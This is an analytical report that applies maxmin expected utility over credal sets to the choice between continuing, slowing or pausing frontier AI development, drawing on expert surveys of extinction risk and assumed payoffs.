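# Continue, slow or pause AI development: maxmin verdicts from four ways of turning AI risk surveys into sets of probabilities

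## Deciding with a set of probabilities instead of one

In surveys, AI researchers and professional forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Their answers range from almost zero to near certainty, and vary widely even among AI experts. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites one study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. Companies and governments have to decide how fast to develop AI while this disagreement remains unresolved.

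The textbook method assigns one probability to each outcome and chooses the act with the highest expected value. A more cautious method uses a set of probability assignments, finds each act's lowest expected value across the set, and chooses the act for which that lowest value is highest. Philosophers and economists call the set a credal set and the rule maxmin expected utility. The rule is simple to apply to a given set, but building the set from survey answers is harder, because there are several reasonable ways to do it and they may lead to different verdicts on AI.

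### Continue, slow or pause

The choice here is between three acts. Continuing means training more capable models at the pace of 2026, with whatever safeguards developers would adopt anyway. Slowing means spreading the same progress over more years and using the added time for safety work. Pausing means stopping the training of frontier models, the most capable ones, until the field meets stated conditions.

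In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in September that developers must advance capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Anthropic has so far done much less. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Below, "slow" means a delay closer to a year or two than to six weeks.

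The important part of a pause is the condition that ends it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He named neither the first limit nor a date, and developers could keep training until they reached the limit, so this is at most a plan for a later pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown that lasts many years. A group of researchers writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describe how states might enforce a stop. Factories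 would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The group thinks such a pause could hold for a decade or more. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that after the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Lifland quotes Amodei rejecting a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes safe development is possible. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. They disagree partly about how likely catastrophe is and partly about how much a given delay would lower the risk. The second question cannot be answered from the surveys'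 headline probabilities.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. This objection is right, so the calculation applies the survey probability only to continued development. A separate assumption, the residual risk, gives the share of that probability that remains if development slows or stops.

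### Two advisers and one worst case

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent what a person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee, with each function standing for one member's opinion. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally as a closed, convex set of probability measures. "Convex" means that any mixture of two measures in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For a single event such as a catastrophe, a credal set gives an interval of probabilities that includes its endpoints.

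Suppose a board must decide whether to open a chemical plant on schedule or delay it for more checks. Opening is worth 10 if there is no serious accident and −90 if there is one. Delaying is worth 4 either way. If p is the probability of a serious accident, opening has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. One adviser puts p at 1% and another at 9%.

| Act | First adviser (1%) | Second adviser (9%) | Average of the two (5%) | Worst over the set |
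|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open on schedule | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A board that averages its advisers' estimates opens the plant, because the average of 5 is higher than the 4 from holding back. A board that uses maxmin compares the worst estimates and holds back, because 4 is higher than 1. Averaging requires weights, and the first board would also hold back if it gave the second adviser's opinion more than 62.5% of the total weight. Maxmin needs no weights, but the board must still decide who counts as an adviser.

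The set also includes the probabilities between 1% and 9%, but they don't affect the verdict. An act's expected utility is linear in p, so it is always lowest at one end of the interval. In the AI problem, all three acts get worse as the probability of catastrophe rises, provided that slowing and pausing each leave a fixed share of the risk in place. The worst case for every act is then the set's highest probability of catastrophe under continued development, called the upper probability or p-max. For given payoffs, p-max is the only feature of the set that affects the verdict. In the base case, which uses one illustrative set of payoffs, maxmin favours continuing when p-max is below 2.5%, slowing between 2.5% and 30%, and pausing above 30%. These thresholds come from assumptions about costs and benefits, not from surveys.

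### What the axioms settle

The standard argument for choosing this way comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1986 working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in its final version in 1989. They start from a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability fits these preferences, because black and red from urn B would each have to be less likely than one half, and their probabilities must add up to one.

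A set of probabilities can explain the preference for urn A. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the worst-case expected winnings from betting on either colour are $40 in urn B and $50 in urn A.

Ordinary expected utility rules this out through an axiom called independence. If someone ranks act f above act g, independence requires the same ranking when each is mixed in a lottery with any third act h, at the same odds. Urn B shows how this can fail. A person is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on red. Suppose a fair coin decides whether they keep their original bet or get a bet on red instead. If the original bet was on red, they have a bet on red either way, worth $40 in the worst case. If it was on black, they win with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50. They prefer the second mixture because it is a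 hedge, but independence requires them to be indifferent between the two.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only for the case where h is a constant, an act with the same result in every state of the world. They call this certainty-independence. A constant c cannot hedge anything, and it moves every worst case in the same way:

min E[αu(f) + (1 − α)c] = α · min E[u(f)] + (1 − α)c

Here α is the chance of getting f, u is utility, and the minimum is taken over the credal set. Both f and g shift in the same way, so their order doesn't change. Gilboa and Schmeidler also find the weaker axiom easier to accept in itself, because people can picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary gamble.

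Weakening independence does not by itself single out the minimum, because someone who ranks acts by their best expected utility over the set also satisfies certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion, which most later writers call ambiguity aversion, excludes this person. It requires that if someone is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them, which can hedge against unknown probabilities, is at least as good as either.

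The remaining conditions are more routine: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. By the theorem, a person's preferences meet all these conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities such that the person ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between everything.

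The set is unique only given a complete list of someone's preferences between acts, and a government that does not yet know whether it prefers slowing to continuing has no such list. Any non-empty closed, convex set is compatible with the axioms, including the interval from 0 to 100% and a set containing only the probability 0.1%, which reduces the rule to ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of the set, either as the beliefs of someone with too little information to form a single prior or as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Sets from surveys are closer to the statistical reading, since the set comes first and the preference follows from it. But a collection of guesses about extinction has no statistical model behind it, so the theorem cannot be used to choose between ways of building the set.

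### What a single answer hides

The set could come directly from the experts if each were asked for more than one number, which is roughly what Lohn recommends. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star has a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have one, which gives what he calls a Plausibility of 4/6. He attributes the gap between the two to ignorance. A person pressed for a single probability might go by the visible faces and say 1/3. The die also gives a credal set. Between zero and three of the hidden faces have stars, so the probability of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6.

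For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A stated probability of 0.25 could come from a division of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes the Plausibility of catastrophe 0.25, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which makes it 0.997. If p-max were the Plausibility, the base-case verdict would be to slow under the first division and to pause under the second, even though the survey answer is the same.

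For the 250-fold gap, Lohn constructs divisions in which the sceptics and the concerned group have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. The Plausibilities are then about 0.50 for the sceptics and just under 1 for the concerned group, a factor of two. The divisions are hypothetical, since nobody asked either group, but they show how little a bare probability reveals about the top of a person's range.

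Lohn acknowledges that combining several experts this way creates problems. He imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, the combined Plausibility is 1. If they assign it to no catastrophe, one standard rule of combination (Dempster's) gives a Plausibility of 0.042, lower than either expert's figure, and another (Yager's) gives 0.32, higher than both. Lohn still makes a good case for asking the extra questions. Until large surveys ask them, they provide only one number per person, and a credal set made from those numbers captures disagreement between people but not each person's ignorance.

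### The worst member and who gets to be one

The main objection to maxmin is that it considers only the worst member of the set. Suppose a hundred more advisers join the chemical plant example, all of whom put the risk at 1%. The average risk falls to about 1.08%, and the expected utility of opening on that average rises from 5 to 8.92. The worst-case expected utility is still 1, so the maxmin board still holds back. In a survey of thousands, one respondent with an extreme view could determine the verdict.

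Defenders reply that the set is supposed to contain only serious candidates, so any opinion that can decide the outcome deserves its place. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, similarly define credal sets as the distributions that are plausible under the available evidence. They also show that if the set includes every distribution, the rule becomes the statistician Abraham Wald's, which compares acts by their worst possible outcome. For the plant, that would mean comparing −90 with 4, whatever probabilities the advisers gave.

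The reply seems correct, but it depends entirely on which answers count as "serious". In the machine-learning problems that Löhr and colleagues study, data can determine which probabilities to include, because their set is a ball around the best estimate that shrinks as similar training examples accumulate. There are no past AI catastrophes to provide such data. One could also replace maxmin with a rule that uses more of the set, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several. Anyone who keeps maxmin needs an explicit method for deciding which answers are serious, and this report uses four.

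The hull is the smallest convex set that contains every estimate collected. For a single probability, it is the interval from the lowest answer to the highest. A trimmed set is the interval left after removing a stated share of the lowest and highest answers. Nested confidence sets are a series of sets, each inside the next. The decision-maker has more confidence in the larger sets and must decide how much confidence the choice requires. A divergence ball contains every probability assignment within a stated distance, called the radius, of a reference estimate such as a survey's median.

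## What the surveys asked and what they found

All four kinds of set start from the same published answers, so every verdict depends on what each survey asked and who replied. Two organisations collected most of these answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute works with smaller groups of experts and superforecasters, who are known for unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

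### Three wordings of the extinction question

The most detailed figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints all three. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The 100-year version added that time limit to the general one.

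The median answers were 5% for the general wording, 10% for loss of control and 5% for the next 100 years. The means were much higher, at 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers.

These results are not logically consistent. Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances. Yet the mean answer was 3.2 points higher among people who got the loss-of-control wording. Given the spread and number of answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had the same pattern in much smaller groups, with medians of 5% and 10%. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points between two surveys is not good evidence of a difference in belief.

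Grace and colleagues give the width of the middle half of the answers, but not where it begins and ends. It is 19 points wide for the general wording, 29 for loss of control and 19.9 for the 100-year wording. The lower quartile must lie between zero and the median, so the upper quartile is between 19% and 24% for the general wording, 29% and 39% for loss of control, and 19.9% and 24.9% for the 100-year wording. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the most likely quartiles are 1% and 20% for the general wording, 1% and 30% for loss of control, and 0.1% and 20% for the 100-year wording. These are inferences from the widths. The exact upper quartile matters most for loss of control, because the base case changes from slowing to pausing at 30%.

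AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the general wording doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A second press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

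The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. Many respondents answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. In 2023, 47% of answers to the general wording were already 10% or higher. Across all three wordings, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, and the pooled mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Researchers did become somewhat more worried, but a set built around the median would move at least twice as far as one built around the mean.

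Portfolio reports that 26% of the 1,489 pooled answers in the 2024 results were 25% or higher. The upper quartile is therefore at least 25%, and probably exactly 25%, since that is a popular round number.

### Tournaments, panels and safety leaders

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran in 2022, asked forecasters how likely two events were by 2100. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, and AI experts gave 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

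Accounts of the tournament disagree on whether it had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. The superforecasters were the larger group. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the AI Impacts paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The small differences in the totals could come from people who skipped the question.

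Grace and colleagues also give 95% confidence intervals for the medians: 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. These intervals describe how uncertain each group's median is, given how few people answered. Individual answers spread far more widely. The only available figure for that spread comes from an informal calculation on a forum, which puts the 95th percentile of the pooled answers at 37% after leaving out seven answers of exactly zero. This report treats the 37% as a figure for extinction, and as provisional.

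In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in which people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it spent weeks examining each other's arguments. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. The 0.1% and 25% that Lohn cites appear to be the same groups' medians at the start. The ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' therefore fell from 250 to about 170, a small change after weeks of discussion.

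In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median answer was 25%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer, 5%, equals the median answer AI researchers gave to the general wording in 2023.

The newest figures come from the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in May and June 2026. The panel put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Bloomberg*, a Greek report by Insider.gr on a Bloomberg article, says the institute asked in late spring about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. These figures are therefore comparable with the tournament's 2.13% and 12%, not with its extinction forecasts.

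The table lists the figures used in the calculations that follow. "Severe disempowerment" is short for AI Impacts' full phrase, and the quartiles marked "inferred" come from the reasoning above.

| Survey | Respondents | Event caused by AI | Horizon | Median (mean) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023, general wording | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% (16.2%) | Middle half 19 points wide; inferred 1–20% |
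| Same survey, loss-of-control wording | 661 AI researchers | Same outcome, through inability to control AI | None | 10% (19.4%) | Middle half 29 points wide; inferred 1–30% |
| Same survey, 100-year wording | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (14.4%) | Middle half 19.9 points wide; inferred 0.1–20% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, general wording | AI researchers; 1,489 across all wordings | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% (18.3%) | All wordings: 51% of answers at 10% or more, 26% at 25% or more |
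| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10–0.75% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49–10%; all groups' 95th percentile 37% (provisional) |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13%; 12% | – |
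| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics; concerned group | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12%; 20% | – |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | Treated here as existential catastrophe | Treated here as open-ended | 25% | Middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% |
| Expert AI panel, wave 9, May–June 2026 | Panel members | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid | – |

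### Who answered

In 2023 AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people it reached took part. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and heard back from 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents left.

Without evidence about the people who did not respond, response rates this low are compatible with almost any result. About 47% of the 2023 answers were 10% or higher. Among everyone invited, that share could be as low as 7%, if all nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, or as high as 92%, if all of them would have given 10% or more.

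AI Impacts' invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, so few people could have joined or declined because of their views on extinction. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. These differences seem to matter little for the extinction questions. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia, and women made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents.

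Region could matter more. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had graduated there gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe. A more representative sample might therefore give higher answers, not lower ones as critics usually suggest.

Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites this against the common suspicion that people already worried about AI are more likely to fill in the survey. The argument is strong, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour promoting a view on it. Dropout can't explain the result either, because 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

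But this supports only the median, and maxmin depends on the highest probabilities in the set. A modest excess of worried respondents could leave the median at 5% and still raise the upper percentiles considerably. Suppose that in 2024 people whose answer was 25% or higher were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They gave 26% of the answers, so they would be only about 15% of the researchers invited, and the upper quartile for that whole group would fall below 25%. The check on people who had thought little about AI cannot rule this out. In 2023, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI gave a median of 9%, which may be a sign of such an excess. They may be better informed, or they may have thought about AI because it worried them, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

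Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey also probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its names. Interviews only partly fill this gap. SMARTmania describes a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts them at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented. The table leaves these interviews out because the interviewees weren't drawn from a defined group, so we can't tell what share of frontier researchers agrees with them.

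The smaller studies also have selection problems. The safety leaders chose careers in reducing the risk they were estimating. The adversarial collaboration recruited people because they disagreed, so its two medians show how far apart informed people can be, but not how many hold either view. Removing the most extreme tenth of answers makes some sense for a survey of researchers but none for a group chosen to represent the extremes.

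### The same question in different forms

The form of the question has the largest known effect on answers about AI risk. As part of the tournament project, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public, all college graduates, for the probability that AI causes human extinction. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller, when they first gave examples of the odds of unlikely events and let people answer in odds. In the base case, the maxmin verdict would be to slow if the set contained only the 5%, and to continue if it contained only the 1 in 30 million.

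We don't know whether AI researchers would react the same way. Grace and colleagues think the researchers' training with numbers may protect them from this effect. They add that if asking for percentages inflated the answers, people used to thinking about small risks should give lower figures, but the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher ones. This second point is weak because, as noted above, worry may have led those researchers to think about AI risk in the first place. It would be easy to test the effect on researchers directly by showing half of the next survey's respondents a list of reference odds.

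Framing certainly affected researchers' answers to other questions in the same survey. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked a different group when machines would be able to do every job, and the 50% date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. On the tasks question, people who named a year for each probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while people who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues conclude that even aggregate answers are not an accurate guide where framing matters this much.

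Framing effects are a problem for all four methods. Each method takes the answers as given and adds a margin for disagreement between respondents, but a bias that affects everyone in the same way creates no disagreement. If asking for percentages inflates everyone's estimate tenfold, trimming the answers more heavily doesn't help, because the middle of the distribution is inflated too.

### Putting the answers on one scale

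This report uses the event in AI Impacts' general wording as the common event, which is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The tournament's extinction question covers only part of this event, since humans could survive in large numbers and still permanently lose control of their future. Its answers are therefore lower bounds on the common event's probability. The questions about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity concern a different event, because humanity might recover from such a disaster, and permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 5.6 times their median for extinction, and the AI experts' was 4 times theirs, so this report keeps the catastrophe figures separate.

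Differences in time horizon matter less, so the calculations use the published figures without adjusting for them. If the yearly risk were constant, the AI experts' 3% by 2100 would become 3.8% over a full century. In the AI Impacts survey, the 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points.

A harder problem is what respondents assumed about policy. The base case needs the probability of catastrophe if development continues, but the general wording asks about the future as a whole, including futures in which governments slow AI down. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a chance q that the world slows or pauses anyway, and that doing so leaves a share r of the risk. If p is the risk under continued development, the answer a should be

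a = (1 − q)p + qrp, so p = a / (1 − q(1 − r)).

If q is 30% and r is 50%, both illustrative values, an answer of 5% implies a risk of 5.9% under continued development, and an answer of 26% implies 30.6%. The correction is small, but it moves the second answer across the switch point between slowing and pausing. No survey in the table asked for q or r, so later sections use the stated answers as the risk under continued development. This makes the verdicts slightly less cautious than the corrected answers would.

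Respondents also differ on whether advanced AI will arrive at all. AI Impacts' survey told them to assume that it will in a separate question on five outcomes from very good to very bad, but not in any of its three wordings of the extinction question. A superforecaster who gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the overall risk at 0.38% must put the risk at 0.76% if it does arrive. The calculations don't adjust for this either and use the unconditional figures.

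The expert panel put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the true pace lies between the two, the overall risk should lie between 2% and 10%, and a cautious set of probabilities would include both ends. These figures don't show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk. Progress may be slow because the technical problems turn out to be hard, and a world in which AI is hard to build differs in many ways from one in which governments hold it back.

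An answer of exactly 0% is hard to defend for an event that nobody understands well, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Zeros hardly affect the top of the range, though. If about 160 people answered the tournament's question, restoring the seven missing zeros would move the 37% from the 95th percentile to roughly the 95.2nd.

High round numbers are a bigger problem for maxmin. An answer of 50% may be a considered estimate or a way of saying "no idea", and an answer of 100% may be a mistake. Grace and colleagues suspected mistakes in another part of the survey, which asked how much AI progress would have suffered if inputs such as funding had been halved. Far more people than they expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. For the extinction questions, they removed only two answers, both outside the 0–100% range. The calculations also use every answer at face value, including the zeros,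 and how much the extreme answers affect the result depends on the method.

Some surveys cannot be put on the scale under any of these assumptions. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed. A person could agree whether they put the probability at 1% or 60%, so the result gives no number for a credal set.

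## Setting the payoffs and finding the two switch points

To turn a survey answer into a verdict, the maxmin rule also needs to know what each act costs and how much of the risk it removes. The base case measures both in one unit, the whole benefit that people can expect from advanced AI. An act's expected loss is

L = d + r × p × K

The surveys supply p, the probability of catastrophe if development continues. The delay cost d is the share of AI's benefit that people lose because it comes later or never comes. The residual share r is the fraction of p that remains after the act, so the probability of catastrophe under that act is r × p. The catastrophe loss K is 10 in the base case. One unit is the benefit of AI, and the other nine are everything people already have or could achieve without AI.

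| Act | Delay cost d | Residual share r | Expected loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1 | 10p | True by definition |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 2p | d assumed; r from a 2026 expert panel |
| Pause | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 + 0.5p | Both assumed |

K is also an assumption. An act's expected utility is 1 − L, so the act with the highest worst-case expected utility is the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

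### Where the verdict changes

Continuing costs nothing at first, but its expected loss rises by 0.1 for every percentage point of p. Slowing starts at 0.2 and rises by only 0.02 per point. The two losses are equal when

p = d-slow / ((1 − r-slow) × K) = 0.2 / (0.8 × 10) = 2.5%

The top of the fraction is the price of slowing, and the bottom is the loss that slowing prevents per unit of p. To compare slowing with pausing, put the extra price of a pause over the extra loss it prevents:

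p = (d-pause − d-slow) / ((r-slow − r-pause) × K) = 0.45 / (0.15 × 10) = 30%

The second switch point is twelve times the first because slowing removes much more risk per unit of payoff lost than moving from slowing to a pause does. Slowing removes 80% of the risk for a loss of 0.2, while moving to a pause removes another 15% of the original risk for a further loss of 0.45.

| Probability of catastrophe p | Continue | Slow | Pause | Smallest loss |
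|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.655 | Continue |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Slow |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Pause |

The verdict changes abruptly at a switch point, but the losses change gradually. At 3%, just past the first switch point, the loss is 0.30 from continuing and 0.26 from slowing, so a board that wrongly continued would lose only 0.04 more. Mistakes far from the switch points lead to larger losses, especially continuing when the risk is high. Slowing when p is really 1% loses 0.12 more than continuing would, while continuing when p is really 50% loses 4.1 more than pausing would.

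The 30% figure also depends on slowing being available. Someone who thinks that competition makes a partial slowdown impossible, but that governments could enforce a full stop, can only choose between continuing and pausing. These are equally good at a probability of 0.65 / (0.95 × 10), or 6.8%, so this person should pause at probabilities between 6.8% and 30%, where slowing is best in the base case.

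For simplicity, the formula counts the full loss from delay even when a catastrophe happens anyway and there is no benefit left to delay. Correcting this moves the switch points to 2.49% and 30.2%, a change too small to justify a longer formula.

### Why 2% and 10% do not measure a slowdown

Slowing's residual share is 0.2, the ratio of the two forecasts for 2100 from the expert panel's ninth wave, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median forecasts for 2050 of 1% and 5%, which have the same ratio. Its median forecasts for 2030, 0.08% and 1%, would give a residual share of 0.08.

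These are conditional forecasts, so they don't measure what a deliberate slowdown would achieve. The forecasts and the effect of a slowdown can differ by the maximum possible amount.

Suppose there are two kinds of world. In one, powerful AI is hard to build and the risk of catastrophe is 1% at any speed of development. In the other, it is easy to build and the risk is 11% at any speed. Slow progress would be a sign that AI is hard to build, so a forecaster who learns that progress is slow might be 90% sure of being in the first world. If she learns that progress is rapid, she might be 90% sure of being in the second. Her two forecasts are

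slow: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

rapid: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11% = 10%

She gives exactly the panel's answers, yet speed makes no difference to the risk in either world. The true residual share of a slowdown would be 1, so slowing would lower the payoff by 0.2 and bring no benefit.

The panel probably does not think this way. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is a reason to expect a deliberate slowdown to help. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. Some of the fivefold difference is probably caused by speed and some reflects what kind of world we live in, but we can't separate the two using the published medians.

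Even if all of it were an effect of speed, the two scenarios differ much more than the two options in a policy decision. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a related survey and describes scenarios of this kind in detail. By 2030, AI in the slow scenario can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. A delay of one or two years would not turn the rapid scenario into the slow one. The slow scenario also doesn't describe restraint, since it includes several more years of steady progress. A forum critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), argues that even this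 scenario asks people to imagine something close to artificial general intelligence by the end of 2030. That seems exaggerated, since the AI it describes can unload dishwashers only in some homes.

All this suggests that 0.2 is too low for a slowdown of a year or two. However, in a deliberate slowdown developers would use the added time for safety work, which the panel's slow scenario doesn't specify.

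A survey could ask about the policy directly, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did for economic policy. They asked respondents how much each of six proposals would change growth and labour force participation. Nobody seems to have asked a large panel how much a two-year slowdown would change the risk of catastrophe. Until someone does, both 0.2 and pausing's 0.05 are placeholders, and only 0.2 has survey data to support it.

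### What people lose by waiting

The losses from delay aren't based on a survey either, but the panel's next wave, in June and July 2026, asked about the benefits of AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The median expert also expects yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million by 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Slow progress would therefore miss roughly 60% of each gain over today's levels that rapid progress would bring: 10 of the 16 added years of life and 1.15 million of the 2 million yearly deaths avoided.

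That is close to pausing's delay cost of 0.65, but the match is mostly a coincidence. Part of the improvement would happen without AI, and again the scenarios differ by much more than a short delay would change. If the 16 years arrived evenly between now and 2100, a two-year delay would lose less than 3% of them. The growth forecasts also imply a modest loss from delay. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year, and the median expert expects 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Starting that faster growth two years late would leave output about 6% lower in every later year. With the 3.5% growth that economists expected for the United States in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, output would be about 3% lower.

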